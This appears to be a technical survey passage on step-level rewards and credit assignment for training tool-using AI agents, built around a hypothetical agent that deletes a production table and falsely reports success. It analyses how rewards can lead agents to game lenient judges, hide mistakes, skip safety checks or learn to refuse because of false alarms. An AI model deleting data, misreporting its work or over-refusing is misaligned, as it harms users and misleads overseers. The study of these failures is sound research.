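Using the value itself as the reward is a mistake, because an agent that kept listing files in the database task would collect 0.80 at every step just for staying in a promising position. Rewarding the change in value would give it nothing for those steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves more generally that rewarding each action by its advantage leads to the same best behavior as rewarding the final result, while rewarding it by the expected success afterward can lead to worse behavior.

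Small samples make these labels noisy. Suppose we run eight continuations before a harmless step and eight after it, and the true success rate is 80% both times. About 37% of the time, the second set will contain fewer successes and the step will look harmful. With eight continuations, we can detect the wrong connection at step 3 about 98% of the time, but many harmless steps around it will also show a drop in successes.

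A cruder rule labels a step correct if any continuation succeeds. The agent still succeeds 30% of the time after the wrong connection, so the probability that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and the rule labels the mistake correct, is $1-0.7^8$, or about 94%.

More continuations reduce the noise but quickly require a lot of compute. Running eight continuations from every step of a 100-step run, with an average length of about 50 steps, takes as many agent steps as 400 complete runs, which outcome training could have used directly. Extra continuations also help less when they tend to succeed or fail together, for example because they depend on the same unreliable server. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred continuations reduce the noise only about as much as nine independent ones.

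Monte Carlo labels also miss whatever the final check misses. If the check doesn't cover side effects, a step that frees disk space by deleting someone's data raises the success rate and gets a good rating. The safety argument for process supervision doesn't apply to these labels, because they reward actions for their later results.

The other way to rate steps is to have a model judge read the run and score each one. This is cheaper and doesn't require restoring old states, but the judge may lack the knowledge to rate a step correctly. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 errors by a judge of computer-use agents. In 27 of them, the judge lacked knowledge of the application and so accepted a wrong menu or a formula with the wrong syntax. Another 15 came from misreading the screen or an interaction. In one case, the judge treated an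 email dated 3/1/2024 as newer than one dated 12/1/2024 and gave the agent full marks for opening it.

Another problem for judges that compare a run with a reference solution is that a different action may be just as good. For *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) had three models vote on whether the reference action was really better than the agent's. They discarded pairs that all three rejected, and people checked some of the split votes. On a sample of 100 pairs, the models' verdicts matched human judgment 96% of the time.

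Labels from a judge and labels from continuations can contradict each other even when neither is noisy, because a judge rates whether a step was sound, while continuations measure whether it changed this agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues measured no drop in the success rate at two thirds of the steps that judges had called mistakes. The choice of labeling method can therefore change what an agent learns.

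### Choosing among an agent's runs

Most of the evidence on tool-using agents concerns choosing among runs, as in the OpenAI experiment. For *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) collected 485 questions that require several tools, such as web search, a calculator and stock data. They trained step-level and outcome-level reward models on runs that GPT-4o had labeled and corrected. When choosing one of 30 runs by a small agent, the step-level model picked a correct run 42.65% of the time and the outcome-level model 23.89%. With a better-trained agent, the figures were 60.25% and about 49%.

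This advantage depends on how the step scores are combined into a run score. The 60.25% comes from scoring each run by its highest-scoring step. With the mean, the minimum or the product, the same reward model scored between 23% and 26%, far below the outcome-trained model. Nath and colleagues explain that these other rules penalize mistakes the agent later repaired, while the highest-scoring step tends to come late in the run. A late step often shows how the run ended, so the step-trained model may have done well partly by judging the result. Scoring by the highest-scoring step would also give the database run a perfect score.

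Step ratings can also supplement a verdict on the result. In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues had model judges choose among eight runs for each question from GAIA, a set of research questions. One method chose the first run the judge considered successful. Another chose the run with the highest share of good steps. A third used the step ratings to choose among the runs the judge considered successful.

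| Judge | Verdict on the result | Share of good steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

For all five judges, using both beat using the verdict alone. But the percentages imply that the test had only 53 questions, so the gain ranged from one question, for two of the judges, to eight. A majority vote on the answers, without any judge, scored 49.1%, and only three judges beat that by using both. The verdict alone also gave no way to rank the accepted runs, so part of the improvement may come from having any tiebreaker.

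The definition of a bad step mattered about as much. When Fan and colleagues stopped marking down steps that merely inherited an earlier error, the best judge's score fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's score without reasoning rose from 49.1% to 52.8%.

Reward models trained on mathematics are little use for judging an agent's next action. Li and colleagues built 984 test cases, each pairing a correct next action with an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 50%. Three reward models for mathematics scored between 50.8% and 52.8%, and one for web browsing scored 49.2%. A 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on such pairs scored 78.6%, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 75.1%.

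That lead comes from one of the four groups of tasks, a set of function-calling tasks called BFCL, where the small model scored 86.4% and Claude 45.9%. Part of BFCL was in the small model's training data. On the other three groups, Claude averaged 84.8% and the small model 76.0%. GPT-5 and Claude both scored below chance on BFCL, which is strange because they were two of the three models that had vetted the labels. BFCL may contain conventions that a model can learn only from examples.

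When Li and colleagues used reward models to choose among eight candidates on real tasks, the reward models that scored higher on the test cases helped the agent more. Those that scored below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without them.

### Training an agent on step ratings

Shang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent, the 7-billion-parameter model UI-TARS, on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and a spreadsheet. In the outcome-only version, every action in a run got the same credit, based on how the run did compared with seven other attempts at the same task. The other versions added a smaller credit based on each action's own rating.

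A judge first divides the run into subgoals, such as "open the privacy settings". It rates each action in the context of the rest of its subgoal, then rates how much the subgoal contributed to the task. An action earns much credit only if both ratings are high. In one spreadsheet run, the agent failed to fill a column on its first attempt and succeeded on its second. Outcome training would credit both attempts equally, but the judge gave the misplaced clicks in the first attempt a low rating.

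| Training | All 140 tasks | 75 training tasks | 65 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Results only | 30.4% | 51.4% | 6.2% |
| Results and steps, rated by an earlier method (SeekJudge) | 31.4% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
| Results and steps, rated by subgoal | 34.5% | 56.4% | 9.2% |

Rating steps by subgoal added 4.1 points overall and gave the best result in all three applications. On held-out tasks, the gain is about two tasks out of 65. Each figure averages three evaluations of the same trained agent, and the trained agents' overall figures have standard deviations above 5 points. We don't know how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

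The comparison also doesn't hold compute equal. All versions used eight attempts per task and 30 rounds of training, but the judge is a 27-billion-parameter model, almost four times the size of the agent, and it reads each run in several passes. On a benchmark of similar runs, it used about 70,000 tokens per run. Rating in the background slowed the collection of runs only from 92.3 to 87.9 per hour, but the judge still required additional compute. Shang and colleagues do not report a comparison in which outcome-only training uses that compute for more runs, so their result shows that step ratings may extract more from a fixed number of runs, which is most useful when runs are slow or expensive.

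### How label errors erode the advantage

Whether step ratings are worth their cost depends on how often they are wrong and on how much the result already reveals. Suppose a judge approves a good step with probability $a$ and a bad one with probability $b$. To find out which of two actions is better, we compare the approval rates for runs with each action. The difference reaches three standard errors after about

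$$n = \frac{9\,[\,a(1-a)+b(1-b)\,]}{(a-b)^2}$$

runs of each kind. The same formula works for results, if $a$ and $b$ are the success rates after the good and the bad action.

| Feedback | $a$ | $b$ | Runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Judge wrong 20% of the time | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Judge wrong 30% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 | 24 |
| Judge wrong 40% of the time | 0.60 | 0.40 | 108 |
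| Result, when the step changes success by 60 points | 0.90 | 0.30 | 8 |
| Result, when the step changes success by 10 points | 0.55 | 0.45 | 446 |
| Result, when the step changes success by 1 point | 0.505 | 0.495 | 45,000 |

The connection at step 3 of the database run lowers the success rate from 90% to 30%. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time provides no more information about this step than the result does. If their errors are independent, using both takes about half as many runs as using either alone, but the saving disappears if judging a run costs as much as producing it. Step ratings help more when a mistake has a smaller effect on the success rate. For a step that changes the rate by 10 points, rating the step takes only a quarter as many runs as rating the result, even if the judge is wrong 40% of the time.

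This favors step ratings on long tasks, where most steps have a small effect. However, the calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random and therefore average out over many runs. Systematic errors persist. If the judge is mistaken about which menu contains a setting, it will approve the wrong click in every run of that task, and more runs will only teach the agent to make that click more reliably. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the agent searches for whatever the judge overrates, as Cheng and colleagues saw when their model learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem.

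Shang and colleagues ran a small test of how label quality affects training. They varied how much of the run the judge considered at once, measured the accuracy of each version of the judge on a separate benchmark, and used each one to train an agent on presentation tasks.

| Step ratings added to the result | Good steps approved | Bad steps approved | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.6% |
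| Judge sees five screenshots at a time | 97.3% | 53.0% | 38.1% |
| Judge treats the run as one group | 98.4% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| Judge divides the run into subgoals | 88.5% | 26.8% | 43.3% |

Agents trained with the two judges that approved at least half of the bad steps did no better than agents trained on results, and one of these judges seems to have made the agent worse. With only 47 tasks, the differences are too small to establish a threshold. But the ranking of the judges fits the idea that a lenient judge rewards mistakes that training on results would have discouraged.

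Including the result in the reward limits this damage, because an agent that follows the judge's mistake still loses reward if the run fails. This doesn't help when the judge approves a harmful step and the final check also misses the harm.

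## How does training pass a verdict on a whole run to its steps?

A failing verdict on the database run shows only that something went wrong somewhere in its ten steps. Training still has to make each step more or less likely in future. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The simplest algorithms give every step equal credit or blame, and a growing number of methods try to assign it more accurately without a rating for each step.

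### Learning from which of two runs is better

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to grade one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such choices into scores for single steps. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. Let $r(A_t)$ be the model's score for step $t$ of run $A$. The Bradley-Terry model, which works like the Elo ratings in chess, gives the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$:

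$$\Pr[A \succ B] = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_A-S_B)}}, \qquad S_A=\sum_t r(A_t).$$

If two runs have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring run's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. When a rater prefers run $W$ to run $L$, the loss is $-\log \Pr[W \succ L]$, and its derivative with respect to the score of any step in the losing run is

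$$\frac{\partial\,\bigl(-\log \Pr[W\succ L]\bigr)}{\partial\, r(L_t)} = 1-\Pr[W\succ L].$$

The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so every step of the losing run gets the same downward push. Suppose a rater prefers a clean run to the database run, and all scores start at zero. The predicted probability is 0.5, so the push on each of the ten steps is 0.5. If we again don't count the false report at step 10 as a mistake, eight sound steps get the same downward push as the wrong connection and the deletion. Every step of the clean run gets an equal push upward.

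Both runs list the project's files and open the configuration file, so the upward and downward pushes on those two steps cancel immediately. The rest of the blame has to average out over other comparisons. Agents count a table's rows about as often in winning runs as in losing ones, so the pushes on that step roughly balance. But they connect to the production database mostly in losing runs, so that step's score keeps falling.

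This worked well on short clips. Christiano and colleagues' agents, trained with 700 human choices, nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to backflip from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to collect. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Seeing more of a run can help a rater judge it, but each judgment then covers more steps.

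### Long runs and rare mistakes

A rough calculation shows how quickly this gets worse. Suppose the wrong connection lowers a run's total score by one point, and every other step's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. That variation often hides the effect of the mistake. Only pairs in which exactly one run contains the mistake are informative, and we need enough of them for the result to differ from a coin flip by three standard errors.

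| Steps per run | How often the run with the mistake loses | Comparisons if half of runs contain the mistake | Comparisons if 1% of runs contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 230 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 55% | 1,500 | 38,000 |

The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the runs and, for rare mistakes, in inverse proportion to how often they occur. These figures describe the start of training, since a reward model that already scores the other steps well could discount some of the variation. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* extends its result on outcome feedback to Bradley-Terry comparisons, under the same coverage condition.

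No number of comparisons can separate two steps that always occur together. If agents deleted the production table every time they connected to the wrong database, putting all the blame on either step would fit the data equally well. Runs in which the agent connects to the wrong database and then recovers make it possible to tell the two apart.

The choices may also not determine the overall level of the scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the predictions when the two clips are equally long, but it can change what the agent should do. An agent that loses a point at each step should finish quickly, while one that gains a point at each step should avoid finishing. Comparing complete runs of different lengths gives some information about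 the constant, because it no longer cancels out.

### Do people add up rewards?

The summed-score model assumes that people judge a clip by what happens in it. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds toward a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because only the second contains a collision. Most people would probably still prefer the driving in the second.

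Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from situation $s$ if every action from then on is the best possible, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$. Then

$$\text{regret}(A)=\sum_t\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr], \qquad \Pr[A\succ B]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))}}.$$

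This model doesn't reward a bad decision for a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins.

If success is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the deletion at step 7 accounts for all the regret in the database run. The wrong connection at step 3 has a regret of zero, because a perfect agent could still reconnect.

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to behavior that better matched people's preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the summed model is still the most common, partly because it is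 simpler to fit.

The two models often agree on complete agent runs. In an environment without randomness, the regret of a run equals $V^*(s_0)$ minus its total reward minus the value of its last situation. Two finished attempts at the same task have the same $V^*(s_0)$, and their last situations have value zero, so their regrets differ by exactly as much as their total rewards. The models differ on unfinished runs, runs with different starting points and runs in random environments. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognize the best action, which is easier on a grid than in a database log.

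The learned step scores also mean different things under the two models. If people compare clips by regret but a developer fits a model that sums step scores, the fitted scores estimate how much worse each action was than the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when the developer then uses these estimates as rewards.

### Narrowing the blame

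Comparing runs with a common beginning removes part of the ambiguity. If two runs share their first $k$ steps, those scores cancel:

$$S_A-S_B=\sum_{t>k} r(A_t)-\sum_{t>k} r(B_t).$$

A developer could restore the database agent to its state after step 2 and run copies from there until one connects to production and another to the test database. Both copies share steps 1 and 2, so comparing them doesn't penalize those steps, and every such pair is informative. In the calculation above, branching at a rare mistake ten steps before the end of a 100-step run would reduce the number of comparisons needed from 38,000 to about 110. But the developer must already suspect where the mistake is and be able to restore the state.

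Developers can also compare two actions instead of two runs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the model's own probabilities as scores, relative to a frozen reference copy. Applied to whole runs, it has the same equal-blame problem, since the score of a run is again a sum. A step-level version compares a good action $a^+$ and a bad action $a^-$ after the same history $h$, with the loss

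$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid h)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\beta$ sets the scale and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. In the database run, $h$ would be the first two steps and the two actions would be the right and the wrong connection. Nothing after step 3 enters the loss.

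*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes two ways to decide which action is better without asking people. SWEET-RL trains a critic with access to the correct answer and the rest of the run, which the agent doesn't have, and uses the critic's judgments for DPO-style training. iStar compares whole successful runs with whole failed ones, then uses the probability ratio at each turn as that turn's reward.

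Another approach gives each step a learned weight. Replacing $\sum_t r(A_t)$ with $\sum_t w_t\,r(A_t)$ makes the blame on a step proportional to $w_t$. But comparisons alone can't distinguish a large weight on a mildly bad score from a small weight on a very bad one. Weights help only if they add other information or an assumption, such as that few steps matter.

One such assumption is that the important steps are those where the agent was unsure what to do. CARL, another method in Zhang's survey, trains only on those steps and matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. It could skip the decisive mistake in the database run if the agent misread the label confidently.

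Finally, a rater who prefers one run could also mark the step that decided the choice. A simple way to use the mark is to model its probability as

$$\Pr[\text{mark } t]=\frac{e^{-r(L_t)}}{\sum_u e^{-r(L_u)}}.$$

When the ten scores are equal, marking step 3 pushes its score down by 0.9 and each of the others up by 0.1. The comparison also pushes every score down by 0.5, so the total push is 1.4 down for step 3 and 0.4 down for each of the others.

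Even unreliable marks could help identify the bad step. Suppose raters mark the right step in 40% of losing runs, close to how often LongRCA's students agreed with each other, and spread their other marks evenly over the remaining nine steps. About 30 marked runs would then separate the bad step from any other by three standard errors. In practice the wrong marks would cluster, for example on the visible deletion, and collecting more marks wouldn't correct that. None of the agent-training experiments described below used such marks.

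### Four runs, one pass or fail each

For tasks that a program can check, developers often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward $R_i$, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. The credit, or advantage, of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every step of the attempt gets this same number.

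Take four attempts at the database task:

| Run | What happens | Reward | Credit for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Connects to the test database and deletes the leftover table | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Same as run D through step 6, then rechecks the address, reconnects and finishes properly | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | Same as run A | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | The original database run | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Run B's wrong connection gets +0.58 because the run succeeded, and run D's harmless reads get −1.73 because that run failed.

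Across the group, some of these errors cancel. All four runs begin with the same two steps, so the three pushes of +0.58 on those steps balance the one of −1.73, if training weights the runs equally. The wrong connection occurs only in runs B and D, so its net credit is −1.15. But the harmless reads at steps 4 to 6 also occur only in those runs, so they get the same −1.15. Only groups with a different mix of runs could show that the reads were harmless.

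A group provides no training signal if all four attempts succeed or all four fail, because every advantage is then zero. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, this happens in 41% of groups.

In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often run-level credit is wrong for individual steps early in training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. About 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress toward the goal, and about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not. Zhang describes another problem, which the developers of the training system RAGEN call the "echo trap", in which agents trained on whole-run rewards start repeating the same safe actions.

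### Comparing actions from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) adds a second comparison within the group. It collects all steps that start from an identical state $s$, whichever run they come from, and compares how those runs ended:

$$A^S(s,a)=\frac{\lambda^{T-t}R-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward of the run that contains the step, $T-t$ is the number of steps left in that run, $\lambda$ discounts rewards that come later, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps from $s$. Training adds this to the ordinary run-level credit.

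Cheng and colleagues' method, GraphGPO, doesn't use the result of the run that a step came from. It joins all runs into one graph, with states as points and actions as arrows, and calculates the length $d(s)$ of the shortest observed route from each state to success. An action of cost $c$ that leads to state $s'$ gets the reward

$$R^G=r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s')+c},$$

where $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success and $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1. States without a route to success count as one step further away than the most distant state that has one. GraphGPO then standardizes these rewards over the actions from each state.

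For runs B and D, the step-level credits are as follows (ignoring GiGPO's discount):

| Step | GRPO: B, D | GiGPO: B, D | GraphGPO: B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: read the project's files | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, −1.73 | 0, 0 |
| 3: connect to production | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.58, −1.73 | −1, −1 |
| 4 to 6: harmless reads | +0.58, −1.73 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 7: B rechecks the address, D deletes the table | +0.58, −1.73 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
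| 8 to 10 of run D | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

Under GiGPO, the credits for the harmless reads cancel out, while the recheck and the deletion get opposite credit. GraphGPO also penalizes the wrong connection in the successful run because it led to a longer route.

The result depends on which runs are in the group. Suppose run B had reconnected immediately after step 3. The graph would contain no route to success from any state after run D's step 4. GraphGPO would penalize that step, a harmless read, for leading into a dead end, and the deletion would get no step-level credit because no run took a different action from the same state. A state counts as a dead end if no sampled run reached success from it, even if the agent often would.

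Basing credit on the shortest route to success can also discourage caution. When the address is already right, rechecking it adds a step without bringing the agent closer to success, so it gets less credit than going straight to the deletion.

Both methods need states that recur exactly. Such states are common in simulated households but rarer in open-ended search, where two agents seldom see the same pages in the same order. Even when two transcripts match, the environments may differ. Zhang proves that if something missing from the log affects both the agent's choice and the result, it may be impossible to tell from the log even whether the choice helped or harmed.

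### Estimating progress inside one run

VinePPO, a method developed for mathematics, estimates prefix values by sampling several continuations from intermediate points. In Zhang's formulation, it credits each step with the run's final result minus the value before that step. On the database run, steps 1 to 3 each get −0.80 and steps 4 to 7 each get −0.30. The errors average out over many runs, but in this one, listing the files gets as much blame as the wrong connection. Crediting each step with the change in prefix value instead removes that noise.

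In mathematics, a continuation needs only the text so far, but for the database agent each one also needs a restored database.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid continuations by measuring how predictable the right answer has become. Their agents answer hard questions by searching a collection of documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the untrained agent reads the transcript so far, and TRACE computes the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ that this copy gives to the correct answer. The remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, with a small constant $\epsilon$, and the credit for the next tool call is

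$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A step that halves the gap earns a credit of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. Suppose a search leaves the gap at 4, opening one of the results reduces it to 2, and a misleading page then raises it to 3. The credits are 0, 0.69 and −0.41. Their sum is $\log(4/3)$, which depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't increase the total by adding useless calls.

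The search gets no credit here, although it found the useful page. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with those of the next two calls, giving later calls less weight. The search then gets +0.12. TRACE also adds a share of the final result near the end of a run. Training combines these turn credits with GRPO's run-level credit.

Tao and colleagues trained two sizes of the model Qwen3 with each method on the same questions, and tested them on four search benchmarks:

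| Training | 4B model, average score | 30B model, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 34.0 | 38.1 |

GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO, probably because these agents rarely return to an identical state. Tao and colleagues also tested variants of TRACE with the smaller model on one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. GRPO scored 30.0. Adding raw changes in log-probability raised the score to 32.4, and the log-ratio formula raised it to 35.5. Spreading credit over too many later calls lowered the score to 28.9. Each variant was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

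TRACE needs a short, known answer, and the database task has none. The nearest equivalent is a closing message saying that the clean-up is done, but that message would probably become more predictable after the wrong deletion too.

A learned critic can handle tasks without a short answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one to predict future reward from the transcript, both before each response and before each token within it. The credit for token $j$ of response $k$ is

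$$A_{k,j}=A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\bigl(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\overline{A_k^{\text{tok}}}\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the token-level part counts. The first term sets the credit for the whole response. The second shifts credit between its tokens, for example toward the ones that name the wrong address, without changing the average.

Training a critic takes extra computation, but the increase can be small. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the original model's 28 layers, which reduced the critic's computing time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on the shopping benchmark WebShop. Success rates were higher than with all 28 layers. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop, ahead of the other methods they tested.

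On long runs, this approach depends heavily on the critic. With Chen and colleagues' settings, a surprise at one turn counts about 10% less for each turn further back, so a mistake 20 turns earlier receives 13% of it. Unless the critic detects the wrong connection when it happens, most of the blame will go to later steps.

### Credit from an agent that has already been trained

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score steps by comparing a trained agent with the model it started from. Their measure, progress advantage, is

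$$A(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

If the untrained model connects to production half the time and the trained agent does so one time in six, that mistake gets a score of $\log(1/3)=-1.10$ with $\beta=1$. Oh and colleagues prove that this score equals the action's true advantage if training has found the best possible agent under a penalty for moving away from the untrained model. This holds even when the environment responds randomly.

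Real training only approximates that ideal, and Oh et al. acknowledge that the approximation is hard to verify. The score also reflects anything the agent learned wrongly. If training made the agent more likely to skip checks, skipping a check gets a positive score.

The scores are useful for choosing among attempts. With eight attempts per task on four agent benchmarks, choosing by progress advantage gave Gemma4-4B an average success rate of 38.8%, compared with 33.1% for a random choice and 45.4% for a perfect choice. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 62.1%, 54.7% and 67.5%. For each task, Oh and colleagues separately chose how to combine token scores, which probably inflates these results a little, though they report that a single fixed rule also beat the competing methods.

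How well the scores identify successful attempts depends on the starting model used to compute them. In a controlled test on the puzzle game Sokoban, choosing among 128 attempts by scores computed with the true starting model found a successful one for every puzzle. Using an earlier version of that model instead beat random choice by only 4.1 points. Companies seldom release the exact starting model, so outside developers will usually have to use a substitute.

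### Tests on success and tests on known mistakes

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Identical states in several runs | Very little | Task success |
| GraphGPO | Identical states; predictable effects of actions | Very little | Task success |
| VinePPO | A way to continue from intermediate points | Many continuations | Correct answers in mathematics |
| TRACE | A short, known answer | A frozen model reads each run | Correct answers in search |
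| VETTA | A critic that predicts future reward | Training a small critic | Task success |
| Progress advantage | A trained agent and its starting model | Two models score each run | Choosing attempts, predicting success, finding labeled mistakes |

Higher success after training is only indirect evidence that a method credited the right steps. A method can raise success by giving feedback earlier or more often, even if it regularly blames the step next to the mistake. The gains are also uncertain. Of the 42 papers that Zhang checked in full, only 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents repeated their training runs.

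Of these six methods, only progress advantage has a reported test on finding a known bad step. Oh and colleagues treated the lowest-scoring step in each Who&When run as the mistake. On the long, hand-built runs, this was about as accurate as AgenTracer, the model trained for the task. AgenTracer's published score on those runs is 20.7%. The result is respectable for a method that needs no step labels, but the method still misses the labeled step in most of those runs.

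## What do agents learn about risky steps from the way they are rated?

An agent trained to finish tasks has little reason to check before deleting something if checking takes effort and the damage rarely affects the result. A simple model with invented numbers shows how large a penalty must be to change that.

Suppose an agent deletes leftover data in many different projects. If it acts at once, it always completes the task and earns a reward of 1, but in 2% of cases it also destroys something the user needed. The final check doesn't cover this harm. If the agent first checks what it is about to delete, it avoids the harm, but the extra steps cost it 0.03 of reward. A rater notices a share $d$ of the harms and deducts $L$ for each one. Acting at once then earns $1-0.02\,dL$ on average and checking earns 0.97, so checking pays only if

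$$0.02\,dL > 0.03, \quad\text{or}\quad dL > 1.5.$$

For checking to score better than acting at once, a rater who notices every harm must therefore deduct more than 1.5 for each one. Failing every harmful run deducts only 1, the value of a success, so acting at once would still earn 0.98 on average, slightly more than checking. If the rater notices only 30% of harms, they must deduct more than 5 for each one they notice.

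Even when the penalty is large enough to favor checking, an agent can take a long time to learn to check. With $d=0.3$, only 0.6% of the runs in which the agent acts without checking lead to a penalty. At $L=6$, checking is better by just 0.006 per run, and it takes about 54,000 runs without checking for that difference to exceed three standard errors. At $L=20$, it takes about 2,700.

Developers can also make the harm more common during training. If acting without checking first destroys something in half of the training tasks, and a program detects it every time, any penalty above 0.06 is enough to favor checking. But the agent may learn to check only in situations that resemble those tasks.

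### How false alarms teach refusal

Large penalties cause trouble when the rater also makes false alarms. Suppose the rater wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless deletions, whether or not the agent checked first. The agent can now also refuse the task, which earns 0 and never leads to a penalty. The average rewards are

$$\text{act: } 1-L(0.02d+0.98f), \qquad \text{check: } 0.97-Lf, \qquad \text{refuse: } 0.$$

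Checking now beats acting at once only if $L(d-f)>1.5$, and it beats refusing only if $Lf<0.97$. With $d=0.3$, the best choice depends on the penalty as follows:

| False alarms | Acting at once is best | Checking is best | Refusing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $L$ below 5 | $L$ above 5 | never |
| 1% | below 5.2 | 5.2 to 97 | above 97 |
| 5% | below 6 | 6 to 19 | above 19 |
| 10% | below 7.5 | 7.5 to 9.7 | above 9.7 |
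| 20% | below 5 | never | above 5 |

Once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 12%, checking is not the agent's best choice at any penalty. As the penalty grows, the agent switches directly from acting without checking to refusing. In Lù and colleagues' test, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about three quarters of the harmless runs. With such a judge, any penalty above about 1.3 would teach this agent to refuse.

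A rater who wrongly flags only unchecked deletions causes a different problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a penalty of 6, skipping the check lowers the agent's score by 0.06 on average, even when the deletion can't do any harm. The agent would then learn to check even before emptying a folder it had created a minute earlier.

### Penalizing the misreading, the deletion or both

In the database run, a rater could penalize the wrong connection at step 3, the deletion at step 7, or both.

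Penalizing the agent only at step 3 teaches it to read the configuration file more carefully. It gives the agent no reason to recheck the address before deleting, because nothing the agent does at step 7 will change the penalty. The agent would also be unprepared for a project in which the file itself has the wrong label. If the rater spotted the mistake from the agent's note that this was the test database, the agent could avoid some penalties by no longer writing such notes.

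Penalizing only step 7 gives the agent a reason to check before deleting, whatever caused the wrong connection. Ordinary reinforcement learning also passes some of this penalty back to step 3, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. About 70% of continuations from step 3 fail. If all of these failures involve deleting the production table, the wrong connection has an expected penalty of $0.7L$. But if the rater penalizes all deletions, not just those of the wrong table, the agent learns to avoid the clean-up.

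Penalizing both steps works best if the first penalty is small and the second is large. An agent that misreads the label but rechecks in time loses little, so it has a strong reason to recover. A large penalty at step 3 could make the agent reluctant to connect to any database, or to reopen the configuration file if that would draw attention to its mistake. Training methods that give every step of a run the same credit can't penalize the two steps differently.

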